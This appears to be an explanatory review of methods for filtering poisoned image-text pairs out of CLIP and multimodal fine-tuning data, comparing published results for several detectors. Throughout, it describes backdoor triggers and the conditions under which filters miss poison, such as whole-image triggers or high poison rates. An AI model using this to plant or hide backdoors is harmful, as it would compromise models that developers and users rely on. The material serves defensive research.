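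By this reasoning, poison should be harder to detect when there is more of it. Huang and colleagues tested this with the patch trigger at poisoning rates of up to 10%. The table gives their AUCs and the average number of poisoned pairs in a batch. In the last column, the suspicion score is the estimated local dimension of the image itself.

| Poison rate | Poisoned pairs per batch | k-distance | SLOF | DAO | Local dimension |
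|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 69.8% |
| 1% | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 102 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| 10% | 205 | 95.4% | 63.0% | 64.9% | 1.2% |
| 10%, with k = 256 | 205 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that their detectors work at poison rates of up to 10%. For SLOF and DAO, this is true only with the larger k, 256. With k at 16 and about 205 poisoned pairs in the batch, a poisoned image's neighbours are mostly other poisoned images. These neighbours are about as isolated as the image itself, so the ratios are close to 1 and the image looks normal. The k-distance is less affected because it doesn't depend on how isolated the neighbours are. Raising k to 256 solves the problem because the 256th neighbour will usually be clean when only about 205 pairs are poisoned.

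A defender who doesn't know the poison rate could use k = 256 from the start. Huang and colleagues found that the AUCs of all three scores changed little between k = 16 and k = 256 at their usual low rates. They also think anyone is unlikely to poison 5% of a web-scale dataset, given the cost. But they tested these higher rates with only one trigger, a patch, which is among the easiest to detect.

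But rarity can't be the whole explanation. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a batch contains about 20 poisoned pairs, enough for all 16 of a poisoned image's nearest neighbours to be poisoned too, yet the AUC is 100%, and it is still almost perfect at 5%. The poisoned images must therefore be farther from one another than clean images are from their neighbours. Huang and colleagues describe the poisoned region as less dense than the clean data, although they also call it tightly clustered.

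In the last column, nearly every poisoned image has a higher local dimension than the clean ones at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, and a lower one at 1%. This may be because of how the estimator uses the distances to an image's neighbours. An isolated image has all its neighbours at almost the same distance, which gives a high estimate. Distances of 0.58, 0.59 and 0.60, for example, give 59. If a few poisoned companions are close by and the other neighbours are far away, the distances might be 0.06, 0.30 and 0.60, which give an estimate of 1. A filter that removed images with high values, as would work at 0.01%, would keep almost all the poison at 1%.

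### Which encoder to use

Huang and colleagues ran most of their tests with two image encoders. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which builds its description of an image from small overlapping regions. ViT-B/16 is a transformer that cuts the image into 16-by-16-pixel squares and relates them to one another. The table gives the AUCs for Conceptual Captions. The poison rate is 0.1%, except for targeted poisoning and the patch on ResNet-50, where it is 0.01%. The last column gives the attack success rate on the ViT before filtering.

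| Attack | ResNet-50, SLOF | ViT, k-distance | ViT, SLOF | ViT, DAO | Attack success on ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.9% | 98.5% | 96.4% | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| Photo filter | 99.6% | 99.1% | 97.7% | 96.8% | 41.4% |
| Warped image | 99.9% | 98.5% | 96.6% | 95.6% | 12.2% |
| Blended second picture | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.4% | 84.5% | 95.8% |
| Faint periodic pattern | 99.7% | 99.3% | 97.3% | 96.1% | 82.9% |
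| Three triggers, one target | 99.7% | 95.5% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 28.5% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 98.7% | 78.3% | 86.2% | 86.8% | 36.2% |
| Targeted poisoning | 100% | 95.7% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 100% |

With ResNet-50, the choice of score hardly matters. DAO is never more than 0.02 percentage points from SLOF in these tests, and the k-distance is at most 0.24 points lower. Even isolation forest, a general method that looks for points a few random cuts can separate from the rest, has AUCs of 98% or more. The poisoned images lie so far from the others that almost any measure of isolation can detect them. Clean-label poison is harder to detect with either encoder.

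With the ViT, the k-distance, which is the simplest score, is best for the five attacks with a single trigger. DAO is usually slightly worse than SLOF, although Huang and colleagues consider it better in theory. To catch 95% of the pairs with the blended picture, a developer would lose 0.07% of the clean pairs (about 1,600) with the k-distance, but 63% (more than 1.4 million) with SLOF. For the patch on ResNet-50, a developer using SLOF could catch the same share of poisoned pairs and lose only 0.25% of the clean pairs, about 5,800.

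Huang and colleagues don't explain why the ViT is a worse surrogate. Part of the reason may be that it learned some triggers poorly, since their attack success rates were low and an image should stand out less if the model has barely learned its trigger. But weak learning can't explain why SLOF detected the blended picture less well with the ViT, because that trigger was more effective on the ViT than on ResNet-50.

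The results with ResNet-50 also hold on other datasets. On Conceptual 12M, which is about four times as large, SLOF's AUC was at least 99.3% for all the attacks in the table. On RedCaps, it was 93.7% for the patch and at least 97% for the rest. SLOF's AUC was 99.4% for the photo filter on RedCaps, compared with 6% for SafeCLIP's early ranking.

From these results, Huang and colleagues advise using ResNet-50 as the surrogate whatever the architecture of the final model. They didn't test this by retraining other architectures, since all the final models in their filtering experiments were also ResNet-50s. The advice is plausible because a poisoned pair that has been deleted can't affect any model. But a different encoder might need fewer of the remaining poisoned pairs to learn the backdoor, or might learn a trigger that ResNet-50 largely ignores and therefore doesn't separate from clean data.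 The ViT, for example, learned the blended picture and the periodic pattern more thoroughly than ResNet-50 did.

### What it costs

The 15 minutes of scoring time that Huang and colleagues report in their abstract is one GPU-hour on four GPUs. Training the surrogate takes about 100 GPU-hours, so scoring is only about 1% of the total GPU time unless the developer already has a suitable model trained on the same data.

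SafeCLIP's warm-up lasts six epochs instead of 30, so a surrogate trained that way should need only about 20 GPU-hours. Training for the full 30 epochs takes about 80 more GPU-hours and raises the AUC for the patch on ResNet-50 from 83% to nearly 100%. An intermediate length might be a better trade-off between compute and AUC, but Huang and colleagues trained all the models for these scores for the full 30 epochs.

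The compute required grows with the size of the dataset, and a training run on Conceptual 12M took about 400 GPU-hours. But it doesn't have to grow with the size of the final model: if ResNet-50 is good enough as a surrogate for any architecture, a developer who plans to train a much larger model can filter the data with a small fraction of the total compute.

### The loss of each pair

Researchers have also looked for poison in signals other than an embedding's position. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) treats a low loss early in training as suspicious. To widen the gap between poisoned and clean examples, it pushes an example's loss back up whenever it drops below a threshold. This holds clean examples near the threshold, but poisoned examples fall below it anyway. The method then isolates a small share of the data with the lowest losses and trains the model to unlearn the connection between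 those examples and their labels.

Huang and colleagues ranked CLIP's pairs by their average loss over the first ten epochs. For the patch backdoor on ResNet-50, this ranking had an AUC of only 28%, so it put poisoned and clean pairs in the wrong order more often than the right one. To catch 95% of the poisoned pairs with it, a developer would have to delete 99.5% of the clean ones. Reversing the ranking would raise the AUC to 72%, which is better than chance but far below SLOF's.

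Reversing it would also make some other results worse. On the ViT, the AUC was 24% for three triggers with one target but 65% for the blended picture, so no single direction suits both. Most ResNet-50 values were between 47% and 62%, so the loss does little to separate poisoned pairs from clean ones in either direction.

One reason, which Huang and colleagues suggest, is that a pair's loss in contrastive training depends on the other pairs in the batch. In the batch of three pairs used earlier to explain CLIP's loss, the deer photo with the cat caption had a loss of 1.41, mainly because the photo was more similar to the dog caption than to its own. Without the dog pair in the batch, the deer pair's loss would have been 0.31. Averaging over ten epochs reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. An ordinary classifier doesn't have this problem, because it compares each image with the same list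 of labels every time.

### The smallest region that preserves the output

*Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (2023) asks how much of an image a model needs to produce the same output. If a classifier answers "banana" because of a checkerboard, the checkerboard alone should be enough, whereas a real picture of bananas needs more of its pixels. The method, Cognitive Distillation, gives every pixel a mask value between 0 and 1 and adjusts the mask m to minimise

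$$\lVert f(x)-f(x_m)\rVert_1+\alpha\lVert m\rVert_1+\beta\,\text{TV}(m)$$

Here f(x) is the model's output for the image, and x_m is the image with the masked-out parts replaced by random filler. The first term keeps the output the same, and the second makes the mask small. The third, total variation, penalises sudden changes between adjacent mask values, so the mask forms smooth regions instead of scattered dots. The score is the sum of the mask values, ‖m‖₁, and in an ordinary classifier a low score suggests that the image is poisoned.

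When Huang and colleagues applied the method to CLIP, they found that poisoned images needed larger masks rather than smaller ones, so they reversed the score. On ResNet-50, the reversed score had AUCs between 95% and 100% for the attacks in the table above, nearly as good as SLOF. On the ViT, it had an AUC of 96% for the blended picture but only 8% for the patch, where the original score would have had an AUC of about 92%.

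A developer would have to guess the direction, and for the ViT the right guess depends on the trigger. Cognitive Distillation is also expensive, since it runs 100 optimisation steps for each image. Scoring Conceptual Captions took 11.2 hours on the same four GPUs, or about 45 GPU-hours, compared with 16 for the loss-based score. (Four of the five researchers who ran this comparison also developed Cognitive Distillation, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.)

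### Attention in a fine-tuned model

Generative models offer another signal. They take an image and a question and write an answer, so each training example contains all three. Many companies let customers fine-tune such a model on their own data, some of which may be poisoned. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a filter for this situation called Believe Your Eyes (BYE). Its surrogate is the model after fine-tuning on the untrusted data.

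These models divide the image into tokens, 576 of them in LLaVA-1.5. When the model produces the first token of its answer, each layer assigns attention weights to the image tokens, which determine how much each part of the image contributes. Rong and colleagues noticed that a small trigger draws most of this attention to itself. They measure the concentration by Shannon entropy. If A_t is the share of attention on image token t, averaged over the layer's attention heads (its parallel attention units), the entropy is

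$$H=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_t\log A_t$$

The entropy of attention is log 576, or 6.4, when it is spread evenly over all 576 tokens, and log 4, or 1.4, when it is spread evenly over four tokens that cover a trigger.

Only some layers react to the trigger. For each layer, BYE fits two bell curves to the entropies of all the training examples and scores the layer by dividing the distance between the curves' means by the square root of the sum of their variances. A layer whose curves have means of 5.5 and 4.0 and standard deviations of 0.5 would score 2.1. BYE keeps the layers that score at least 2.0, averages each example's entropy over them, fits two curves to these averages and removes every example in the lower group. The developer then fine-tunes the original model on the rest.

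Rong and colleagues tested this on four datasets of 6,000 to 10,000 examples. They poisoned 10% of the examples in each by placing a black square in the centre of the image and replacing the answer with "Backdoor Attack!". Between 92% and 100% of the examples BYE removed were poisoned. The table shows recall, followed by the attack success rate before and after filtering.

| Dataset | LLaVA: recall | LLaVA: attack success | InternVL: recall | InternVL: attack success |
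|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (science questions) | 94.7% | 97.3% → 0.1% | 97.9% | 97.1% → 9.0% |
| IconQA (diagrams) | 86.4% | 87.9% → 0% | 91.0% | 92.1% → 6.9% |
| Flickr30k (captions) | 80.3% | 82.8% → 1.4% | 82.0% | 76.6% → 12.4% |
| RSVQA (satellite images) | 99.4% | 99.9% → 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% → 7.2% |

Recall doesn't explain the difference between the two models. On the satellite images, BYE missed about six of 1,000 poisoned examples with LLaVA, and the attack never worked afterwards. With InternVL it missed about two, but the attack still worked 7% of the time. Either two examples are enough to leave a weak backdoor in InternVL, or the remaining successes have some other cause.

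BYE is also sensitive to its threshold for choosing layers. When Rong and colleagues used every layer, about half of the removed examples were clean. When they raised the threshold from 2.0 to 3.0, no layer qualified, so BYE had nothing to measure. An attacker might spread several patches over the image to avoid the filter. This reduced recall from 95% to 89%, but the attack still succeeded only 1% of the time.

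All of these triggers were small patches. *TCAP* (Liu, Fang and Cong, 2026) tested BYE with triggers that cover the whole image and newer models. It reports the F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of removed examples that are poisoned). The last column gives the lowest of the three results for the paper's own filter, also called TCAP.

| Trigger | BYE, InternVL2.5 | BYE, LLaVA-NeXT | BYE, Qwen3-VL | TCAP, lowest of the three |
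|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.9% | 6.7% | 25.1% | 96.4% |
| Blended second picture | 0.0% | 2.8% | 15.9% | 95.0% |
| Faint periodic pattern | 9.9% | 7.7% | 9.8% | 86.8% |
| Warped image | 4.0% | 8.4% | 16.6% | 81.6% |
| Change to image frequencies | 9.6% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 82.9% |

Liu and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, but their result for the patch on InternVL2.5 agrees with the original, so they probably ran BYE correctly. The failures on whole-image triggers follow from the entropy formula. To recognise a pattern spread over all 576 tokens, the model may attend to all of them, which raises the entropy towards its maximum of 6.4 instead of lowering it.

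In one case this made the filter keep mostly poisoned examples. With the blended picture on LLaVA-NeXT, BYE caught 14% of the poisoned examples in ScienceQA, and only 1.6% of what it removed was poisoned. So of about 620 poisoned and 5,600 clean examples, it kept some 530 poisoned ones and hardly any clean ones. The model fine-tuned on the remainder answered no ordinary question correctly and gave the attacker's output every time.

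The poor results for patches on newer models need a different explanation. With Qwen3-VL, BYE caught nearly all the poisoned examples but also removed about two thirds of the clean ones. With LLaVA-NeXT, it caught only 7% of the poisoned examples. Liu and colleagues infer that recent models don't necessarily concentrate their attention on a patch, even when they have learned to respond to it.

TCAP measures how much attention goes to the image as a whole, to the user's question, and to the system instructions, which are the fixed text surrounding both. A trigger makes the share for the system instructions unusually low in a few attention heads and unusually high in others. TCAP finds the ten heads in the last eight layers that best separate a small group of examples from the rest, and each of these heads votes on every example. A statistical model weights the votes by how reliable each head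 seems to be. The method looks for an unusual minority on either side, so nobody has to decide in advance whether high or low values are suspicious.

Its settings may be harder to choose than the results suggest. For the periodic pattern on LLaVA-NeXT, the F1 score was 90% with ten heads, 62% with eight and 1% with six. Liu and colleagues could measure this because they knew which examples were poisoned.

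BYE and TCAP also need the poison to be common enough to form its own group, whereas SLOF with a small k works better when poison is rare. Liu and colleagues tested poisoning rates from 5% to 20%, and Rong and colleagues used 10%. Attacks on CLIP typically poison about 0.01% of the data. At that rate, a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples would contain one poisoned example, which is too few to fit a bell curve. The results for BYE and TCAP are therefore weak evidence of how well they would filter a web-scale dataset.

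Diffusion language models start from a fully masked answer and fill in its tokens over several steps in no fixed order, so they have no fixed first token. For these models, *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the poisoned model to repair its own training data. The method estimates how much hiding each image token would change the model's initial predictions, hides the most influential tokens and has the model answer again. With the trigger hidden, the model usually gives a normal answer, which replaces the attacker's. Further fine-tuning on the rewritten data reduced attack success from over 90% to less than 5% in most tests.

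Wan and colleagues found that this removed the backdoor more effectively than fine-tuning on only the truly clean examples, which are what a perfect filter would keep. But their model already had the backdoor, and triggered images with correct answers are useful for unlearning it. A final model trained from scratch on filtered data has no backdoor to unlearn if the filter has removed enough of the poison.

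## Scoring pairs with a public pretrained model

A developer can score the pairs with a public pretrained model, such as OpenAI's CLIP, instead of training a surrogate. This model has never trained on the attacker's pairs, so it should give them a low similarity no matter how long it was trained, whereas SafeCLIP's surrogate has to stop training early.

The change of model also affects which signals are useful. A model that has never learned the trigger should embed a deer with a small checkerboard in the corner among other deer, so the isolation that SLOF and DAO measure should be missing. Huang and colleagues measured AUCs of nearly 100% for patches with a surrogate trained on the poisoned data. When Li and colleagues ran the same detector on a patch backdoor in the TraceGuard paper, it removed 4.8% of the poisoned pairs and 5.0% of the clean ones, which is no better than chance. The missing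 isolation may explain the difference, if the embeddings in the later test came from a model that hadn't learned the trigger.

### Removing pairs with low similarity

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2023) proposes the simplest filter of this kind. A CLIP model trained on clean data scores the similarity of each image-text pair, and the developer deletes pairs that score below a threshold. The paper intended the method for fine-tuning, where the developer already has a trained model.

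Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, tested the same rule for training from scratch on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions. They computed the similarities with the model they were training instead of a clean CLIP. They did this after the first epoch on the poisoned data, when the gap between clean and poisoned pairs was widest, and set each threshold using their knowledge of which pairs were poisoned. The table gives the share of clean pairs lost at four poison rates.

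| Poison rate | Clean pairs lost when 75% of the poison is removed | When 85% is removed | When 95% is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 15.7% | 23.3% | 38.1% |
| 0.01% | 44.3% | 62.3% | 87.7% |
| 0.1% | 98.3% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| 0.5% | 95.8% | 96.3% | 97.1% |

At poison rates of 0.1% and above, the ranking was backwards, because the model already gave most poisoned pairs a higher similarity than nearly all the clean ones. Yang and colleagues trained new models only for the two thresholds that removed less than 30% of the clean data, both at the lowest poison rate. Targeted poisoning still succeeded more than half the time, compared with 93.75% without a filter. The text gives 53.84% and the table 58.3%, which would be 7 out of 13 images and 7 out of 12. Yang and colleagues seem to count the poison rate per attacked image, so 0.005% means 50 poisoned pairs per image. The thresholds would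 then have left about 12 and 7 of them, still more than the three that Carlini and Terzis used.

A clean public model filters the same attack much better. Li and colleagues used a pretrained CLIP to filter a sample of about 100,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions by similarity. This removed all the targeted poison and 4.8% of the clean pairs, and the attack stopped working. The two results aren't strictly comparable because the samples and the amounts of poison differ, but one would expect such a gap if the first model had begun to learn the false captions and the second had not.

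Catching the last few poisoned pairs is harder. Chen and colleagues tested the similarity filter against nine attacks on Conceptual Captions. For the patch backdoor, its AUC was 99.6%, but removing every poisoned pair also removed 34% of the clean ones, much like filter A in the toy example. Averaged over the nine attacks, the AUC was 96.1%, and removing every poisoned pair also removed 45.8% of the clean ones. Many clean captions on the web describe their images badly, so some poisoned pairs will always match better than many clean ones.

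The similarity filter also depends on the attacker using a false caption. Li and colleagues tested it on 19 attack configurations, with a cut-off that removed about 5% of each dataset. It caught 97% or more of the poison for the patch backdoor, for targeted poisoning and for BadCLIP, which optimises its trigger. It caught 9% for an attack that uses ordinary words as triggers, 1% for one that uses concepts already in the pictures, and none for Shadowcast and MP-Nav, two fine-tuning attacks that link one concept to another while keeping each text plausible for its image. The average recall was 36.5%. The maintainers of some web datasets, including LAION-400M, selected their pairs by CLIP similarity, so any poisoned pair that was there from the start has already passed this test.

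### CASCADE

CASCADE, the filter that Chen and colleagues propose, builds on plain similarity by adjusting for images that are hard to describe and by comparing doubtful captions with those of the pairs most likely to be poisoned.

For the adjustment, CASCADE uses a small network from ClipCap, an image-captioning model. The network turns an image's embedding into the embedding of a suitable caption. CASCADE measures how similar the image is to this generated caption and to its actual caption, then takes the absolute difference. Chen and colleagues call the result cross-modality consistency, although a high value means that the image and caption are inconsistent. The numbers below are invented.

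| Pair | Similarity to generated caption | Similarity to actual caption | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer photo, "a deer in a field" | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Deer photo, "An image of cat" | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Abstract pattern, "blue texture" | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

A similarity filter would rate the last two pairs as almost equally suspicious. CASCADE separates them because even a good caption for the abstract pattern would have a similarity of only 0.17.

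It then fits three bell curves to the differences. A pair with a probability above 0.8 of belonging to the lowest curve counts as clean. The 100 pairs with the largest differences become a reference set of likely poison, and the remaining pairs count as uncertain. In tests with eight of the attacks, between 92% and 98% of the reference pairs were poisoned. Chen and colleagues don't report this figure for the ninth, a clean-label attack, which should be the hardest for this step because its captions match the images.

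The second stage looks only at captions. All the captions in a backdoor attack name the same target, so their embeddings lie close together. CASCADE gives each uncertain caption a nonconformity score α, which is 1 minus its average cosine similarity to the reference captions. "A photo of a cat" might have an average similarity of 0.85 to references that all mention cats, for a score of 0.15, while "a lighthouse at dusk" might have 0.40, for a score of 0.60. CASCADE also scores each reference caption in the same way against the other references. With q references, the conformal p-value of an uncertain pair is

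$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\alpha_i\ge\alpha\}}{1+q}$$

where # counts the references whose score is at least as high as the pair's own. Suppose there are 99 references and two of them score at or above the caption being tested. Then p = (1 + 2)/(1 + 99) = 0.03. Only 2 of the 99 likely poisons are as unusual as this caption, so it probably isn't one of them. At a significance level of 5%, CASCADE keeps the pair. If 60 references scored at or above it, p would be 0.61 and CASCADE would remove it. This is the reverse of the usual practice in anomaly detection, where a small p-value leads to rejection, because the hypothesis under test here is that the pair is poisoned.

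Chen and colleagues tested CASCADE on Conceptual Captions at a poison rate of 0.5%. The table compares CASCADE with the similarity filter and DAO.

| | Similarity filter | DAO | CASCADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUC over nine attacks | 96.1% | 92.9% | 98.7% |
| Average false positive rate at full recall | 45.8% | 7.9% | 5.8% |
| The same, patch backdoor | 34.1% | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| The same, clean-label backdoor | 40.3% | 18.9% | 11.5% |
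| The same, BadCLIP | 64.8% | 8.7% | 15.4% |

At its average false positive rate of 5.79%, CASCADE discards about 173,000 of nearly three million clean pairs. The comparison with DAO is less certain than it looks because DAO's published false positive rates and AUCs conflict. A filter that catches every poisoned pair at a false positive rate of 2.1% must have an AUC of at least 97.9%, since each poisoned pair outranks at least 97.9% of the clean ones. The paper gives DAO an AUC of 95.3% for the patch backdoor, and the conflict is even larger for the blended picture. At least some of DAO's numbers must therefore be wrong or come from different runs.

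A developer also couldn't choose the cut-off behind the 5.79% without knowing which pairs are poisoned, because it is the point at which the filter removes the last poisoned pair. In a separate test with five of the attacks at the same poison rate, recall was between 98.2% and 100%. Recall of 98.2% would leave about 270 of 15,000 poisoned pairs in the dataset. The paper doesn't report how many clean pairs CASCADE removed in that test.

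After filtering, the average attack success rate fell from 80.4% to 0.12%, and ImageNet accuracy was 58.2%, compared with 59.7% after training on clean data. Models trained from scratch on Conceptual Captions reach less than 20% accuracy on ImageNet, so the final models here must have started from pretrained weights. They then trained for ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.000001. A few hundred leftover poisoned pairs have less influence on such a model than on one trained from scratch, so the attack success rate may not be as low for models trained from scratch.

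In return, CASCADE needs little compute. It added 12 minutes to a training run on a machine with four GPUs, whereas training a surrogate on the same dataset takes about 100 GPU-hours.

### What the guarantee permits

The conformal p-value guarantees a limit on how often CASCADE keeps a poisoned pair, provided that the pair and the 99 references are random draws from the same population of poisoned pairs. The pair's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five highest. At a significance level of 5%, CASCADE therefore keeps a poisoned pair at most 5% of the time.

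Even if CASCADE misses only 5% of poisoned pairs, as promised, an attack on a web dataset could still succeed. Conceptual Captions has about 3 million pairs, so a poisoning rate of 0.5% means 15,000 poisoned pairs, and missing 5% of them would leave 750. Carlini and Terzis produced a backdoor that worked half the time with 300 poisoned pairs in the same dataset.

With 100 references, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or just under 1%, so at any stricter level CASCADE would keep none of the uncertain pairs. Even at 1/101, the guarantee allows about 149 misses. A larger reference set would permit a stricter level, but it would also contain more clean pairs. With 400 references, the share that were really poisoned fell to between 81% and 92%.

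The guarantee also covers only the second stage, because a poisoned pair that the first stage accepts as clean never gets a p-value. And the references aren't a random sample of the poison, since CASCADE picks the 100 worst mismatches. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the assumption of random sampling as an approximation. The assumption is least plausible for an attack that mixes crude and subtle pairs, because the crude ones would fill the reference set.

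Clean pairs in the reference set do limited damage, because they mostly cause clean data to be lost. Suppose 8 of the 100 references are clean. Their captions bear little resemblance to the others, so they have high scores. An uncertain but clean caption that scores below five of those eight gets a p-value of at least 6/101, or 0.059, and CASCADE removes it at the 5% level. CASCADE would also remove most of the uncertain captions from a dataset without any poison, because they would look no more unusual than the references, which would all be ordinary mismatched pairs.

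CASCADE therefore needs a fair amount of poison in the dataset to work. The published tests cover poison rates from 0.3% to 10%. At 0.01%, only 300 of the 3 million pairs in Conceptual Captions would be poisoned, and a third of those would have to be the 100 worst mismatches in the dataset to fill the reference set. The clean pairs that CASCADE removes may also be concentrated in the class the attacker chose. If the target is "banana", true captions about bananas resemble the references more than captions about lighthouses do.

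### TraceGuard's six features

TraceGuard also uses a public CLIP, but it compares each pair with its neighbours in the dataset instead of judging it on its own. Li and colleagues argue that a small set of poisoned pairs must push the model repeatedly in the same direction, and that this repetition leaves traces even when every pair looks plausible. They measure six features.

Two of them are called Neighbour Support. For the image-to-text direction, TraceGuard finds the k images most similar to the pair's image and averages the similarity between the pair's own text and theirs:

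$$S_{x\to y}(i)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_x(i)}\langle e_y(y_i),\,e_y(y_j)\rangle$$

Here N_x(i) is the set of neighbouring images, y_i is the text of pair i, and e_y gives a text's embedding. TraceGuard uses ten neighbours, but the invented example in the table uses three. The table shows the captions of the three images nearest to a deer photo, and how similar each caption is to a false and a true caption for that photo.

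| Caption of the neighbouring image | Similarity to "An image of cat" | Similarity to "a deer in a field" |
|---|---|---|
| "a deer at the edge of a forest" | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| "two deer in the snow" | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| "wildlife in a meadow" | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Neighbour Support (average) | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The false caption gets less support, which makes the pair more suspicious. The text-to-image direction instead starts from the captions nearest to "An image of cat" and measures how similar their images are to the deer photo.

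The third feature, the Image-Text Support Gap, subtracts this support from the neighbours' average similarity to the original item. If the three neighbouring images have an average similarity of 0.85 to the deer photo, the gap is 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45 with the false caption and 0.15 with the true one. TraceGuard calculates the gap in both directions and keeps the larger.

The fourth feature, Neighbour Disagreement, compares where two steps through the dataset lead when they are taken in different orders. From the poisoned deer pair, a step to a similar image and then to a similar caption leads to other deer, while a step to a similar caption and then to a similar image leads to cats. The feature measures the distance between the two sets of destinations. This distance is 0 if the destinations are the same. If each order leads to four pairs with a probability of 0.25 each and no pair is in both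 sets, it is the square root of 8 × 0.25², or about 0.71.

The last two features are based on short phrases in the caption. Text-Span Frequency measures how common each phrase is in the whole dataset and keeps the highest value, since an attacker has to repeat the target. Text-Span Erasure Gain is the largest increase in Neighbour Support from deleting any one phrase. If the poisoned caption is "a cat on the grass" and the neighbouring captions are about deer on grass, deleting "a cat" might raise the support from 0.45 to 0.57, a gain of 0.12.

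No single feature works for every attack. At a threshold that flags 5% of clean examples, Neighbour Disagreement caught 90% of Shadowcast's poisoned examples but only 9% of those from the attack with word triggers. Text-Span Frequency caught all of the word-trigger examples. For BadCLIP, the best feature caught 28%. Some features even made poisoned examples look less suspicious than clean ones. Shadowcast's examples had unusually large support gaps, as expected, but MP-Nav's had much smaller gaps than clean examples, so a filter that removed examples with large gaps would have kept all of MP-Nav's.

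### From rankings to removal

TraceGuard converts the six features to percentiles, since their raw values have different scales, and combines them into five rankings. One uses the geometric mean of the two Neighbour Support percentiles, and another uses Neighbour Disagreement alone. Two more use the higher of the erasure gain percentile and one other percentile, which is frequency in one ranking and the support gap in the other. The fifth uses the highest of all six percentiles. TraceGuard then counts how many of the five rankings place each example in their top 10%.

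The method uses as its base the ranking whose top examples also have high counts. To set the cutoff, it tries top shares p from 1% to 70% of the dataset and calculates the contrast c for each, the average count inside the share minus the average count outside. It chooses the share with the highest p × (c − 2), provided c is at least 1. The contrasts below are invented.

| Share removed | Contrast | p × (c − 2) |
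|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8 | 0.018 |
| 2% | 3.6 | 0.032 |
| 5% | 3.2 | 0.060 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 0.040 |
| 20% | 1.6 | −0.080 |

TraceGuard would start with the top 5%. The rule will rarely choose more than 20%, because five rankings with 10% each give an average count of only 0.5 per pair. Even if the top 30% of pairs held all the counts, their contrast would be only 1.67, and the value in the last column would be negative.

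This first selection is provisional. TraceGuard looks for phrases that are common among the selected examples but rare in the dataset, and forms an alternative set of all the examples that contain them, whatever their rank. If it finds no such phrases, it looks for a sudden drop in feature values near the top of a ranking and considers ending the selection there. It removes the alternative with the highest contrast, or the original selection if no alternative qualifies.

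Much of the filter's accuracy comes from the refinement. For MP-Nav, the first selection contained 5% of the poison and 20.1% of the clean data, and the final one contained all of the poison and 4.4% of the clean data. For an attack triggered by concepts in the image, recall rose from 13.5% to 100% and the false positive rate fell from 15.1% to zero. The initial rankings found only a few poisoned examples, but these were enough to identify a phrase or a gap that could be used to find the rest.

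### Results on 19 attack configurations

Li and colleagues report an average recall of 98.4% and an average false positive rate of 5.4%. Recall was never below 90%. The highest false positive rate was 16.2%, for BadMLLM, an attack on the fine-tuning of generative models. On datasets with no poison, TraceGuard still removed between 5% and 20% of the data. When Li and colleagues removed the same number of examples at random in three of the attacks, the attacks barely weakened, so the choice of examples matters more than the number.

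For models trained on the filtered data, the attack metric, usually the attack success rate, was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 configurations. The paper gives figures for five of the other six in its text and shows the sixth only in a chart, where it falls between 1% and 10%.

| Attack | Recall | Attack success before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicTextCLIP | 91.3% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
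| TokenSwap | 92.1% | 82.5% | 39.2% |
| CBV | 90.0% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| BadCLIP++ | 100% | 91.4% | 3.2% |
| CorruptEncoder | 100% | 0.02% | 1.7% |

Detection didn't fail in the last two rows. For BadCLIP++, models trained without any of the poison still gave the attacker's answer about 5.6% of the time, probably through ordinary errors. CorruptEncoder was designed for models that train on images alone and never worked in this setting. The first three rows have the lowest recalls of all 19 configurations, and for every other attack TraceGuard caught more than 99% of the poison. A drop in recall from 99% to 91% was apparently enough for an attack to succeed.

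ToxicTextCLIP is the clearest case. The published percentages are consistent with 900 poisoned pairs, of which TraceGuard would have missed 78. In a separate run, Li and colleagues removed only the poison that TraceGuard had detected, and the attack succeeded 79% of the time. When they also removed the missed pairs, it succeeded 1.6% of the time. The plain similarity filter did better on this attack, with a recall of 93.7%, and lowered the attack's success rate by 46 percentage points. The TokenSwap result is harder to interpret, because the attack's success rate fell to 39.2% in one run and to 6.3% in another with the same recall.

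These averages also combine very different situations. The poison rates follow the papers that introduced the attacks, and half of the examples in TokenSwap's dataset were poisoned. The image-text tests mostly used samples of about 100,000 pairs, a small fraction of what a developer would collect from the web. TraceGuard is also slower than CASCADE. Scoring and selection took three to four hours on its largest dataset, which had about 592,000 examples.

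### The choice of public model

All these results come from one pretrained model, OpenAI's CLIP with a ViT-B/32 image encoder, which cuts images into larger squares than ViT-B/16 does. Li and colleagues repeated the detection tests with four other models and published the results for each attack. The figures below are averages of those results over the 19 configurations.

| Pretrained model | Average recall | Average false positive rate |
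|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 72% | 6% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 67% | 5% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 63% | 13% |
| SigLIP Base | 28% | 9% |

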